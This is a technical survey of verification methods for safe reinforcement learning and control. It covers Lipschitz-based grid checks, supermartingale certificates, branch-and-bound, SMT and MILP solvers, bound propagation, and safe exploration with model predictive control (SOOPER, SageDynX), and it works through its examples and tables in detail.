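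Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. The usual product of the layers' constants is too large because it assumes the most sensitive path through each layer always leads into the most sensitive path through the next. Their method weights each neuron by how strongly it affects the output. In their small example, the first input changes one hidden neuron by 4 and another by 1, and the second neuron affects the output twice as much as the first. The usual bound is (4 + 1) × 2 = 10. Counting the first neuron at half weight gives (2 + 1) × 2 = 6.

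A further step writes the ReLU as half the identity function plus half the absolute value. For the identity half, the program can multiply the two layers' matrices before bounding them, so effects with opposite signs cancel. This lowers the bound to 4, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant. On the networks from the experiments, the whole calculation took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB took 0.5 seconds to find a first bound, which was 40% larger on average, and usually needed over 100 seconds to find a bound lower than this method's.

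Finally, their program refines the grid only where this could help. If a grid point itself violates the original condition, a finer grid can't fix it, so the point goes back into the training data. Otherwise the program splits the cell, more finely the further the point was from passing.

Badings and colleagues ran each task ten times with a 30-minute limit and counted a task as failed if three or more runs timed out. The last column shows their own implementation without the logarithm or the tighter constants.

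| System | State variables | Average time for 99.9999% | Highest probability without the improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 42 seconds | 99.9% |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 175 seconds | none |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 137 seconds | 80% |
| Steering between two obstacles | 2 | 137 seconds | 80% |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 454 seconds | none at 90% or above |
| Planar robot | 3 | failed (400 seconds for 99.99%) | none |

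In preliminary tests by Badings and colleagues with four state variables, the most they tried, the program certified probabilities of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. So the improvements raise the certified probability by several orders of magnitude and the dimension by one or two state variables. Badings and colleagues write that neither grids nor branch-and-bound methods scale with the dimension of the state space.

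The policies in the table came from training that penalised steep policies. With standard reinforcement learning algorithms and no penalty, the program still certified most two-variable policies at 99.9999%, but no single choice of training settings worked for all of them.

Research on supermartingale certificates continues. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) links them to the value functions of reinforcement learning. A value function also served as v in the 2017 pendulum experiment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about monitoring the certificates while a system runs.

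### Known noise and unknown dynamics

These methods assume that the engineer knows the dynamics f and the exact probability distribution of the disturbances. The 2017 algorithm instead assumes a deterministic machine that is partly unknown, so more measurements make its test easier to pass. More data does not make the wind less random, so if a supermartingale check fails because of strong gusts, the engineer needs a better controller, a better V or a larger target set.

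The probabilities also mean different things. In the 2017 theorem, a failure probability of 5% covers the whole learning process and every later run under a certified policy, because all of these runs are safe if the confidence bounds hold. A reach-avoid probability applies to each run separately, because every run has new disturbances. If each run is certified to succeed with a probability of at least 92.1%, the guaranteed probability that 100 independent runs all succeed is only about 0.03%. With 99.9999% per run, it is at least 99.99%.

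A real drone has both problems, since its engineers know neither its dynamics nor the wind exactly. In principle, a program could combine the two tests by adding the model error L_V βσ to the margin in the expected-decrease test. The larger margin would leave less room for τK, so the same V might pass only on a finer grid. The program would still need the noise distribution. Lechner and colleagues list safe exploration in random environments as future work, and Badings and colleagues list certificates that tolerate errors in the dynamics.

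## Solvers and bounds that check whole cells

A grid test evaluates the change in v at single states and relies on a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between. A program that has the formulas for the dynamics, the policy and v can instead compute a bound on this change that holds for every state in a cell, so the limit on point queries doesn't apply to it. Researchers have used such methods to check stability certificates for systems with eight, ten and twelve state variables, though the ten- and twelve-variable examples have important caveats.

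### A bound for a whole cell

In the earlier closed loop, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) with v = x², v changes by −0.75x² over one step. On the cell from 0.4 to 0.5, x² is at least 0.16, so v falls by at least 0.12 at every state in the cell. This bound needs no Lipschitz constant. A grid test of the same cell starts from the change at the centre, −0.152, and adds the Lipschitz constant times the cell's half-width, 0.05. With the composed constant 3, it adds 0.15 and the cell only just passes. With the constant 6.08 from the 2017 formula, the cell fails.

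Programs often get such bounds from interval arithmetic. If x is between 0.4 and 0.5, v is between 0.16 and 0.25 now and between 0.04 and 0.0625 after the step, so the change is at most 0.0625 − 0.16 = −0.0975. This bound is weaker than −0.12 because the calculation treats the two values of v as if they could come from different states.

On wider cells, this loss can make the bound too loose to prove that v decreases. For the cell from 0.2 to 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a change of at most +0.0225, although v falls by at least 0.03. Splitting the cell at 0.35 gives upper bounds of −0.009 and −0.06 for the two halves, which proves that v decreases throughout the cell.

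This procedure is called branch and bound. If the bound shows that v falls throughout a cell, the program is finished with that cell. If the program finds a state where v doesn't fall, it can stop with a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the cell and checks each of the smaller cells. Bobiti and Lazar's repeated halving already worked this way, and the newer methods differ mainly in how they compute the bounds.

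### Satisfiability solvers

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) trained a controller and a neural network Lyapunov function together, and checked the function with a satisfiability solver. Such a solver decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a list of conditions. Here it searches for a state in the region at which v either isn't positive or doesn't decrease. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. If it finds one, the method adds it to the training data and trains the network again.

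The solver, dReal, can handle sines and other nonlinear functions. It uses interval bounds and splits the state space when the bounds are inconclusive. It allows a small tolerance, so it may report a failure where the conditions hold only narrowly.

dReal struggles with deeper networks. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, timed it on a pendulum. To confirm that v is positive, it needed 0.06 seconds for a network with two layers and 55 seconds for one with three, and it didn't finish within an hour for one with four. In the same tests, the 2019 training method certified 29% of the pendulum's state space, compared with 23% for a standard quadratic function. For systems with four or more state variables, its training didn't converge in a reasonable time.

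### Mixed-integer programming

Networks with ReLU units allow a different kind of check, because each unit is linear on either side of zero. Suppose a unit's input z is between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Its output y = max(0, z) then satisfies these conditions exactly, where b is a switch that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

With b = 1 they force y = z, and with b = 0 they force y = 0. If the dynamics are also piecewise linear, the search for a state where v doesn't fall becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear conditions and some whole-number variables. The solver branches on the switches instead of the state variables. With 100 undecided units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but with good bounds the solver can rule out most of them without trying each one.

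Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Lyapunov-Stable Neural-Network Control*. Their largest example was a 3D quadrotor with twelve state variables. They trained a neural network to approximate the dynamics with a piecewise linear function. The certificate applies to this approximation, and it covers the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error. In 2023, *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* applied mixed-integer programming to other discrete-time systems. Wei and colleagues point out that both papers assume exact dynamics without disturbances.

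### Linear bound propagation

Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU exactly. Bound propagation is faster because it bounds each ReLU between two straight lines instead. For example, when the input z is between −1 and 1, the output max(0, z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Bound propagation combines these bounds layer by layer to get a linear upper bound on the change in v. The maximum of this bound is easy to find because a linear function on a box is largest at a corner.

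The lines leave a gap of up to 0.5 at z = 0. Splitting the problem into the cases z < 0 and z > 0 removes the gap, because the ReLU is linear in each. The program α,β-CROWN combines this kind of splitting with bounds computed for many cells in parallel on a graphics card. In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues used it in *Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, which also covers controllers that receive only sensor readings instead of the full state.

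Bound propagation becomes inaccurate when it has to bound a nonlinear v and nonlinear dynamics together. Two methods from 2026 address this, one by limiting how sharply v can bend and the other by dividing the state space into pieces where v is linear.

### Bounds from slopes and curvature

Wei and colleagues build v from a Lipschitz network, whose layers cannot stretch distances beyond a chosen limit. The weights of such a network also give bounds on its second and third derivatives. For ordinary networks, comparable bounds on the second derivative grow much faster with the number of layers.

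To see how these bounds help, let F be the change in v in the one-variable example, z the centre of a cell and δ its half-width. If the second derivative of F never exceeds H in size, then everywhere in the cell

F(x) ≤ F(z) + |F′(z)|δ + ½Hδ²

For the cell from 0.4 to 0.5, this bound gives −0.152 + 0.034 + 0.002 = −0.116, close to the true value of −0.12. A test that uses only F(z) and the true Lipschitz constant gives −0.077. Bobiti and Lazar's local test has the same structure as the first bound, with a slope at the centre and an allowance for curvature. Wei and colleagues add a version that also uses the third derivative, and apply the bounds to neural networks on a graphics card.

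They also ran their branch and bound with only point values and Lipschitz constants, which is in effect an adaptive grid. The table shows the average times for v with two layers.

| System | State variables | Checking that v is positive | Checking that v decreases | Decrease check with Lipschitz constants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.31 seconds | 0.71 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
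| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.35 seconds | 13 seconds | over 4 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.79 seconds | 8.4 minutes | not tested |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | 9.1 seconds | 9.5 hours | over 12 hours |

Both versions split cells in the same way, so the better bounds explain the difference. They weren't worth the extra computation for the pendulum, but for the cart-pole they cut the running time from more than four hours to 13 seconds. dReal also failed to finish the decrease check within four hours for the cart-pole and twelve hours for the arm.

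The decrease check takes much longer than the positivity check, probably in part because it includes the controller. The controller is a ReLU network, so it has no second derivative at its kinks. Wei and colleagues use only a Lipschitz constant for it, so the controller's part of the error shrinks in proportion to the cell's width instead of the width squared.

The run times still grow quickly. The time for the decrease check rises by a factor of 19 from two state variables to four, by 38 from four to six, and by 68 from six to eight. These are different machines, so the factors are only a rough guide, but if the factor of 68 also applied to each of the next two steps, checking a system with twelve variables would take about five years.

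Worst-case theory gives similar results. Suppose the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a second derivative of at most 1 on the unit cube, and the program must find its minimum to within 0.001. The table shows the number of cells from Wei and colleagues' formulas, omitting constant factors.

| State variables | Lipschitz constant only | With slopes and a curvature bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
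| 8 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 12 | 3.0 × 10⁴² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The curvature bound halves the exponent of the required accuracy, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The result also requires a smooth function, so it applies to the positivity check but not to the decrease check with a ReLU controller. Actual runs need far fewer cells, because the program can stop splitting a cell as soon as its bound has the right sign.

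Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed by any branch-and-bound verifier grows rapidly with the dimension and that verification can eventually become intractable. They call this an open problem. These methods still divide the state space into cells, as a grid does, but with good bounds most of the cells can be much larger.

### Dividing the state space along the network's own lines

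A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with boundaries between the pieces where a unit switches on or off. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) introduced a program that lists all these pieces for networks with one hidden layer and checks each one separately.

Both conditions are simpler on a single piece. A linear function has its minimum at a corner, so the program can confirm that v is positive by evaluating it there. The slope of v is constant on the piece, so the rate of change of v is a fixed weighted sum of the components of the dynamics. For example, v = |x₁| + |x₂| has four pieces, one per quadrant. Where both variables are positive, v changes at the rate f₁(x) + f₂(x), and the program only has to show that this sum is negative.

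In the first version, a sampling-based optimiser searched each piece for the state where v falls most slowly. It is guaranteed to find that state only as the samples become infinitely dense, so it could miss a violation, and its result was not strictly a proof.

The first version was still faster than α,β-CROWN. For a system with four state variables and a network with 80 hidden units, it checked 876,655 pieces in 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN proved nothing within two hours. With 50 hidden units, the first version found three violations in 390 seconds. For that network, α,β-CROWN confirmed the decrease condition on seven of the eight parts of the region, but examined 136 million branches of the last part without reaching a conclusion.

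Later in 2026, *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues) extended the program to networks with several hidden layers. It also replaced the optimiser with branch and bound inside each piece, using linear upper bounds on the dynamics.

To find the pieces, the program starts in one and crosses its faces into the neighbouring pieces until it finds no new ones. It then divides each piece of the first layer along the boundaries of the second layer, and repeats this for each later layer. Different processors can work on different pieces without waiting for each other. In a separate test, the program listed 6.4 million pieces of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, while two other programs didn't finish within an hour.

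The next table lists some systems for which the new version trained and verified v. The last two columns compare the check of the finished v with the same check by α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | Pieces | Training and checking | Final check | Check by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 43 seconds | 12 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 3,010 | 53 minutes | 143 seconds | over 1 hour |
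| Epidemic in 6 places | 6 | 256 | 8 seconds | 3 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Epidemic in 10 places | 10 | 107 | 77 seconds | 3 seconds | over 1 hour |

Hyperlyve also helps with training because it returns a counterexample from every piece that fails. In an early round for the Lorenz system, three programs each found a first violation after about two seconds, and Hyperlyve found 220 more in the next nine seconds. Training on many violations at once may reduce the number of rounds.

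Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking these conditions is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violation is therefore easy to confirm once found, but no known fast method always finds one or proves that none exists. Like Ahmadi's result on cubic systems, this result concerns the worst case.

### How much the ten-variable results show

In the table, the four-variable arm is much harder than the ten-variable epidemic, which is an unusually easy system. The number of state variables alone is therefore a poor measure of progress.

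Each of its state variables is the share of people infected in one place. In the simplest case there are two places, people recover at rate 1, and each place infects the other at rate 0.3:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 0.3(1 − x₁)x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 0.3(1 − x₂)x₁

Shares can't be negative, so v = x₁ + x₂ is positive everywhere except at zero. Adding the equations gives v's rate of change, −0.7(x₁ + x₂) − 0.6x₁x₂, which is negative away from zero, so the proof doesn't need a computer.

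The same idea works for any number of places, as long as small outbreaks die out at an exponential rate. The nonlinear part of the equations only slows the epidemic, so a weighted sum of the shares is a Lyapunov function. A linear programme can find suitable weights even for hundreds of places. Hyperlyve trained a network and verified it without this shortcut, which is an achievement. But its result for ten places is weak evidence of how well it would handle a quadrotor with ten variables.

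Wayment and colleagues had also tested the system ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³ with up to ten variables in their first paper. Its variables don't affect each other, and v = |x₁| + … + |x₁₀| obviously falls. This v has one piece for each combination of signs, so the number of pieces doubles with each added variable and reaches 1,024 for ten. The check took 115 seconds, compared with 740 for α,β-CROWN.

The epidemic networks had far fewer pieces because they had only 24 hidden units, regardless of the number of places. The computation needed to list the pieces depends on how complicated v has to be, and a small network may not be enough for a machine with strongly coupled parts. The eight-variable robot arm of Wei and colleagues is more informative about such machines because its joints interact. However, they limited the joint angles to roughly ±30 degrees, so the certificate covers only part of the arm's normal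 range.

### The equilibrium and the edge again

Methods that bound whole cells have the same difficulty near the equilibrium as the grid test, and rounding errors add to it, so the verifiers leave out a small region there. Yarbrough and colleagues give the size of this region as about 0.01 and 0.0001 for two tools that use dReal. Their own method leaves out only states where every variable is below 0.000001. The region can be this small because the slope of their v is constant within each piece, so the program only has to bound the dynamics.

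Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, closes the gap completely for a broad class of systems. He multiplies a known local Lyapunov function V₀ by a factor that contains the neural network:

V(x) = V₀(x) × exp(N(x) − N(0))

The exponential is always positive, so V is positive wherever V₀ is. V also decreases near the equilibrium. For example, if ẋ = −x and V₀ = x², the logarithm of V changes at the rate −2 − xN′(x). If the slope of N stays between −4 and 4, this rate is negative whenever |x| is below 0.5. This holds however the network was trained, so a solver only has to check the states further out.

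The edge of the region needs attention too. Hyperlyve checks that v decreases throughout a given box, and Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified. But a system can leave the box while v decreases, and nothing is known about v outside. One of their test systems shows how far it can go:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂

The box runs from −10 to 10 in both variables. Starting from x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 10, the system leaves the box in less than 0.1 units of time, and x₁ climbs to about 4,000 before the system returns and converges. This system is stable everywhere, but in another one the same certificate could hold while trajectories leave the box and never return. The certificate proves a region of attraction only for a level set inside the box, or for the whole box if the system can't leave it, as in the epidemic.

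Wei and colleagues use a level set and choose its level from the smallest value of v at sampled states on the boundary. This level can be slightly too high if v is lower between the samples. Their timings don't include a check of the whole boundary. Liu's method requires that check, which should take much less computation than the decrease check because the boundary has one fewer dimension and the check doesn't involve the dynamics.

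### Known equations and learned models

All these methods assume a known formula for the dynamics, whereas the 2017 algorithm was designed for a machine whose dynamics are partly unknown. If the formula is wrong, a correct proof about it may not apply to the machine.

Wei and colleagues describe how to allow for a wrong formula. Suppose that a model f̂ predicts the rate of change of the state and that its error is never larger than ε(x). The rate of change of v is then at most

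∇v(x)·f̂(x) + |∇v(x)| × ε(x)

where ∇v is the gradient of v. This is essentially the upper bound from Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2016 method, which evaluates it at grid points, while the new verifier can bound it over whole cells.

Wei and colleagues emphasise that the resulting guarantee is exactly as strong as the error bound, which they leave to others to find. If ε comes from a Gaussian process with confidence intervals, the guarantee holds with the same probability as those intervals, and all the earlier problems with multipliers and unknown norms remain. If the error doesn't vanish at the equilibrium, the machine may never settle there, and the certificate shows only that it ends up in a small region around that point.

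For the larger systems, their certificates hold only if the errors are very small. Wind can change the six-variable quadrotor's horizontal acceleration by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, or 0.03% of gravity. For the robot arm, the allowed force is 0.025 newtons, about half a percent of the weight of its last link. A learned model would need comparable accuracy throughout the region for these certificates to apply, which seems very demanding for a real drone. A controller trained to tolerate larger errors might do better, but the experiments don't show how much.

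An error bound for a learned model of an unknown machine also requires data from the whole region, unless the engineer can rule out unexpected behavior by other means. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) learns a model of the dynamics and then verifies v with dReal. This is the method by Zhou and colleagues that needed nine million samples for the Van der Pol oscillator. Although dReal did not need a grid, the error bound still required one because the unknown machine can only be measured at individual points.

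Unlike the 2017 algorithm, the three methods from 2026 prove stability in continuous time, as if the controller reacted instantly. The proofs therefore don't cover a digital controller, although the difference may be negligible if the controller is fast. Another difference is that the 2017 algorithm changes its policy as it learns and needs a new certificate each time. With 50 rounds, the number of measurements in the pendulum experiment, and 9.5 hours per check, as for the robot arm, the checks alone would take about 20 days.

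## Safe reinforcement learning without a certified region of the state space

To explore safely, a learner only needs to verify that it can recover from wherever its next action might lead. Some methods therefore check one planned path at a time instead of finding every state from which recovery is possible, so the computation for each check doesn't grow exponentially with the number of state variables. However, these methods no longer prove that the machine settles at an equilibrium.

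### Planning a way back

In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies only the first action, and then plans again from the new state. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, adapts this standard technique to a machine whose dynamics are partly unknown. As in the 2017 algorithm, the engineer supplies a prior model, and a Gaussian process learns that model's error.

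The engineer also supplies limits on the states and actions, a small safe set, and a backup controller. The backup controller must be able to keep the machine within those limits forever from any state in the safe set. For a self-driving car, Koller and colleagues suggest a simple linear controller that keeps the car near the centre of its lane.

At every step, the program looks for a plan of T actions that keeps the machine within its limits and ends in the safe set for all dynamics within the model's confidence bounds. It applies the first action and then looks for a new plan. If it can't find one, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The machine therefore always has a complete route to the safe set, though it may never follow one to the end.

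Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays within its limits at all times. This is much stronger than a separate guarantee for each step, because small risks can add up over many steps.

A state is recoverable in this scheme if a valid plan starts there, but the program never computes the set of all such states. For each candidate plan, it predicts T steps with one Gaussian process per state variable. For a quadrotor with twelve variables and T = 4, that is 48 predictions per candidate. If the optimiser tries a thousand candidates, it needs 48,000 predictions, compared with about 10³⁷ points in the grid for the same quadrotor.

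However, the program has to repeat this work at every control step, while a policy that has passed the 2017 check needs no further checking. Finding a plan is also a difficult optimisation problem, so the program may miss a plan that exists, which makes the learner more cautious but not less safe.

### How far the uncertainty spreads

After one step, the model's error bars give a small region that contains the next state. The second prediction has to hold for every state in that region, so the regions usually grow with each step. Koller and colleagues enclose each region in an ellipsoid. They map the ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the prior model, then enlarge it to cover the model's uncertainty and the approximation error.

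With one state variable, an ellipsoid is an interval. Take the earlier example x(t+1) = 1.2x + u, with a prior model x + u and a learned correction accurate to within 0.02. If the current state is within r of the predicted one, the next state is within 1.2r + 0.02 of its prediction. Suppose actions can't exceed 0.2 in magnitude and the safe set runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The table shows the greatest distance from zero at which a valid plan exists.

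| Steps in the plan | Half-width of the last interval | Farthest state with a valid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.107 | none |

A longer plan gives the motor more time to bring the system back, but after four steps the interval is wider than the safe set, so no plan can pass. If better data makes the correction accurate to within 0.005, the four-step interval has a half-width of 0.027, and the learner can go as far as 0.55.

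These intervals are too wide because they are calculated as if the controller will not react to errors along the way. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with a feedback rule that corrects each action in proportion to the deviation from the predicted state. With a correction of −0.7 times the deviation, the half-width in the example stays below 0.04, however long the plan is. The correction uses some of the motor's strength, so the planned actions have to leave enough for it.

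With several state variables, the ellipsoids make the method even more cautious. The error bars form a box, and any ellipsoid that contains the box must extend beyond it. For twelve variables, the smallest such ellipsoid is about 3.5 times as long as the box along every axis. The method also allows for errors that no single smooth function could produce, because the model can be wrong in opposite directions at consecutive steps even if both start from almost the same state.

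In *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) write that most practical approximations of this kind are either overly cautious or weaken the safety guarantee. They instead draw complete functions from the Gaussian process and require one plan to work for all of them. Each function is consistent from step to step, so the predicted paths spread out less. But a finite number of samples will almost never include the exact true dynamics, so a rigorous guarantee also needs a margin around the sampled paths.

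### Exploring a pendulum and moving a cart-pole

Koller and colleagues first let their program explore a simulated pendulum with a 0.15-kilogram weight and a half-metre rod. The prior model left out friction and understated the mass, much as in the 2017 experiment. The program began with 25 measurements from the safe set. They compared plans of one to five steps by how much information the measurements collected with each plan length gave about the model's error.

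Plans of four steps worked best. With one-step plans, the learner could go only one step outside the safe set and soon had little left to discover. Longer plans produced less information at first because uncertainty was large at the end of the plan, but they overtook the shorter ones as the model improved. Five steps were still too many. Koller and colleagues suggest changing the plan length during learning, which fits the scalar example.

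A short safety plan doesn't extend far enough ahead to judge performance well. A racing driver, for example, has to think further ahead to plan the speed out of a bend than to plan an emergency stop. Koller and colleagues therefore make the program compute two plans together, a short one that leads to safety and a longer one that aims for good performance. Both must begin with the same action.

Choosing the best action and then replacing it with the nearest safe one can keep a program from reaching the best safe state. Suppose a system at 0 can stay there or move to −1 or 1. The state −1 has the highest reward but is forbidden, and 1 has the second highest. A learner that ignores the limits always chooses −1, and the nearest safe action is to stay at 0. The system therefore never reaches 1, although it could do so safely.

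The second task was to move a simulated cart-pole along a rail without letting the pole fall. The goal was at 2.6 and the rail ended at 3, so the cart could overshoot by at most 0.4. The learner started without data and had eight attempts of 50 steps each. Koller and colleagues repeated this six times, for a total of 48 attempts per setting in the table. The comparison method has the longer plan and approximate limits on the probability of a violation, but no plan for returning to a safe set.

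| Steps in the longer plan | Failures without a safety plan | Final cost without it | Failures with a two-step safety plan | Final cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

With 15 steps, the safety plan raised the final cost by only 7% and prevented all failures. The cost averages leave out failed attempts, which favours the comparison method. With shorter plans, safety raised the cost much more, and without a longer plan the learner never found a reasonable strategy.

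Even if the 48 attempts were independent, having no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The formal guarantee doesn't provide a better figure, because Koller and colleagues again fixed the confidence multiplier at 2. They give no running times but expect that an optimised version could run in real time. Most of the computation goes into the Gaussian process predictions, so they limited the model to 150 measurements.

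### Learning without resets

To measure an uncertain state, a learner has to steer there using a model that is wrong around that state. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* introduces SageDynX, an algorithm that learns the dynamics during one continuous run. The paper points out that an earlier method from 2025 also kept a path back to safety, but could learn only unknown limits and needed exact knowledge of the dynamics to reach its targets.

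Each plan in SageDynX must stay within the limits and end in the safe set under all plausible dynamics. Under at least one of them, it must also pass through a state where the model is still uncertain. If the machine follows the predicted path, the learner gets its measurement at that state. If the machine ends up far from that path, the prediction must have been wrong at some state along the way, and the learner has collected data there. Either way, it learns something, so it doesn't need the resets that the 2017 algorithm relies on.

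This argument requires a bound on how far the predicted and actual paths can separate when the model is almost right. If each step can enlarge a deviation by a factor of L, errors of 0.001 per step can add up to 0.19 after 20 steps with L = 1.2, but only to 0.009 with L = 0.9. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the length of the plan when L is above 1.

SageDynX replans after each useful measurement without first returning to the safe set. It can stop before exploring everything, once a cautious estimate of the reward it can already achieve is close enough to an optimistic estimate of the best possible reward. The proof bounds the number of rounds, and unlike the 2017 bound, this one doesn't include the number of grid points.

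The amount of data can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. For the squared exponential kernel, the paper proves that any method with this kind of performance guarantee needs, in the worst case, a number of measurements proportional to at least

(σ²/ε²) × (log(B/ε))^(q/2)

where σ is the noise level, ε the permitted loss of performance, B the bound on the norm of the dynamics, and q the number of state variables. If B/ε = 100, the second factor is 21 for four variables and about 9,500 for twelve. For a rougher Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5, the corresponding factors are about 1,600 and four billion. This result is about near-optimal performance, not safety. A learner with too little data stays safe but has to be more cautious.

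In simulations, SageDynX controlled a racing car with four state variables and a drone with six, which had to trace a heart shape despite aerodynamic disturbances. Its total tracking loss, measured relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics, was about a tenth of that of a method that never updated its model and of one that finished exploring before starting the task. Each plan for the car took 32 milliseconds on average to compute on a laptop.

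*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* uses a similar planning scheme with a faster approximate model. The planner chooses the plan with the highest total uncertainty among those that satisfy the same kind of limits and end in a safe state.

### Staying within limits without settling down

All these planning methods guarantee that the machine stays within its limits, but they don't guarantee stability. An example is the system x(t+1) = 1.2x + u again, now with exact knowledge of the dynamics, stronger actions, and the limits −0.9 and 0.9. A policy sets u = 0 while x is between −0.75 and 0.75. Above 0.75 it moves the system to 0.1, and below −0.75 it moves the system to −0.1.

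From 0.1, the state grows by 20% per step and reaches 0.89 after twelve steps. The policy then returns it to 0.1 and the cycle repeats. The system never breaks its limits, but zero is an unstable equilibrium, because even the smallest deviation eventually grows beyond 0.75. No function v could decrease at every step, because the system keeps returning to the same states.

A planner could permit this behaviour. If the safe set runs from −0.2 to 0.2, one strong action can bring the system into it from any state in the cycle, so a valid plan always exists. Exploration may even keep the system moving, because standing still yields little new information.

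For many tasks this is an advantage. A guarantee about limits suits a racing car, which has no resting state to return to. An engineer who wants the machine to settle can stop the exploration and follow the last valid plan into the safe set. The machine then converges if the backup controller is stable there. But without a certified region of attraction, nobody knows in advance how large a disturbance the machine could survive.

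### A cautious policy as the fallback

Planning a guaranteed path with a Gaussian process is hard when the observations are images or the model is a large neural network. Wendl and colleagues instead use a policy that is already known to be safe but performs poorly. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns to improve on this prior policy and switches to it when necessary.

They define safety by a cost that the machine incurs in undesirable states, for example when it hits an obstacle. The expected total, with a discount factor γ, must not exceed a budget d. Before each action, the program checks whether

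(cost so far) + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

Here s is the current state, a is the learner's proposed action, and t is the number of steps since the start. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes action a and then follows the prior policy. If the condition fails, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

For example, let the budget be 10 and the cost so far 4, and ignore discounting. If taking the learner's action and then following the prior policy is estimated to add at most 5, the total is at most 9 and the learner may proceed. If the estimate is 7, the total would be 11 and the prior policy takes over. The learner can therefore enter states that the prior policy would normally avoid, as long as the prior policy could still leave them within the budget.

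Finding the worst plausible dynamics for Q would take too much computation. Wendl and colleagues use the model's mean prediction and add a surcharge to the cost wherever the model is uncertain. In the theorem, the surcharge is the model's standard deviation multiplied by

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √q) × β/σ

where C is a bound on the cost and the kernel, β is the confidence multiplier and σ the noise level. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, this factor is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at one step would then add about 6 to the estimated cost, so a learner with the theoretical factor would probably leave most decisions to the prior policy.

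The learner trains in its own model of the world. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would collect from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can collect more reward by itself. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages it to gather data that will later let it take more ambitious actions.

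Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. They also prove that its average shortfall in reward, compared with the best safe policy, approaches zero as the number of episodes grows. Both results assume a calibrated model, Gaussian noise, and known bounds on the Lipschitz constants and the norm of the dynamics. The prior policy must be safe for all dynamics that seem plausible at the start, and its expected cost must not exceed that of the best policy from any state. Unlike SageDynX, SOOPER needs a reset at the end of each episode.

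A policy can keep its expected cost within the budget and still cause serious accidents. If a crash costs 100 and happens in 5% of runs, the expected cost is 5, which satisfies a budget of 10. Koller and colleagues had already objected to this type of guarantee because individual violations can be arbitrarily large and frequent. Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because a crash late in a run adds little to the expected cost. An engineer can set a smaller budget. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states as future work.

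### Simulated robots, camera images and a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated control tasks against SAILR, an earlier algorithm with a backup policy, and two standard methods that do not guarantee safety during learning. They trained each prior policy under altered dynamics, then let SOOPER learn under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, none of the other methods that stayed within the budget clearly outperformed it.

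They generally measured costs as averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. The theorem's guarantee is also about an average, but it discounts future costs, unlike the measurements.

In another test, SOOPER had to swing up a cart-pole from camera images. Each observation consisted of three 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images, or 12,288 numbers. A pretrained image network compressed them, and SOOPER learned how the compressed description changes over time. It satisfied the constraint and came close to the best possible performance. A grid over 12,288 variables would be too large to check, but the cart-pole's state has only four variables. The result therefore shows that SOOPER can handle large observations, which is easier than controlling a machine with thousands of independent moving parts.

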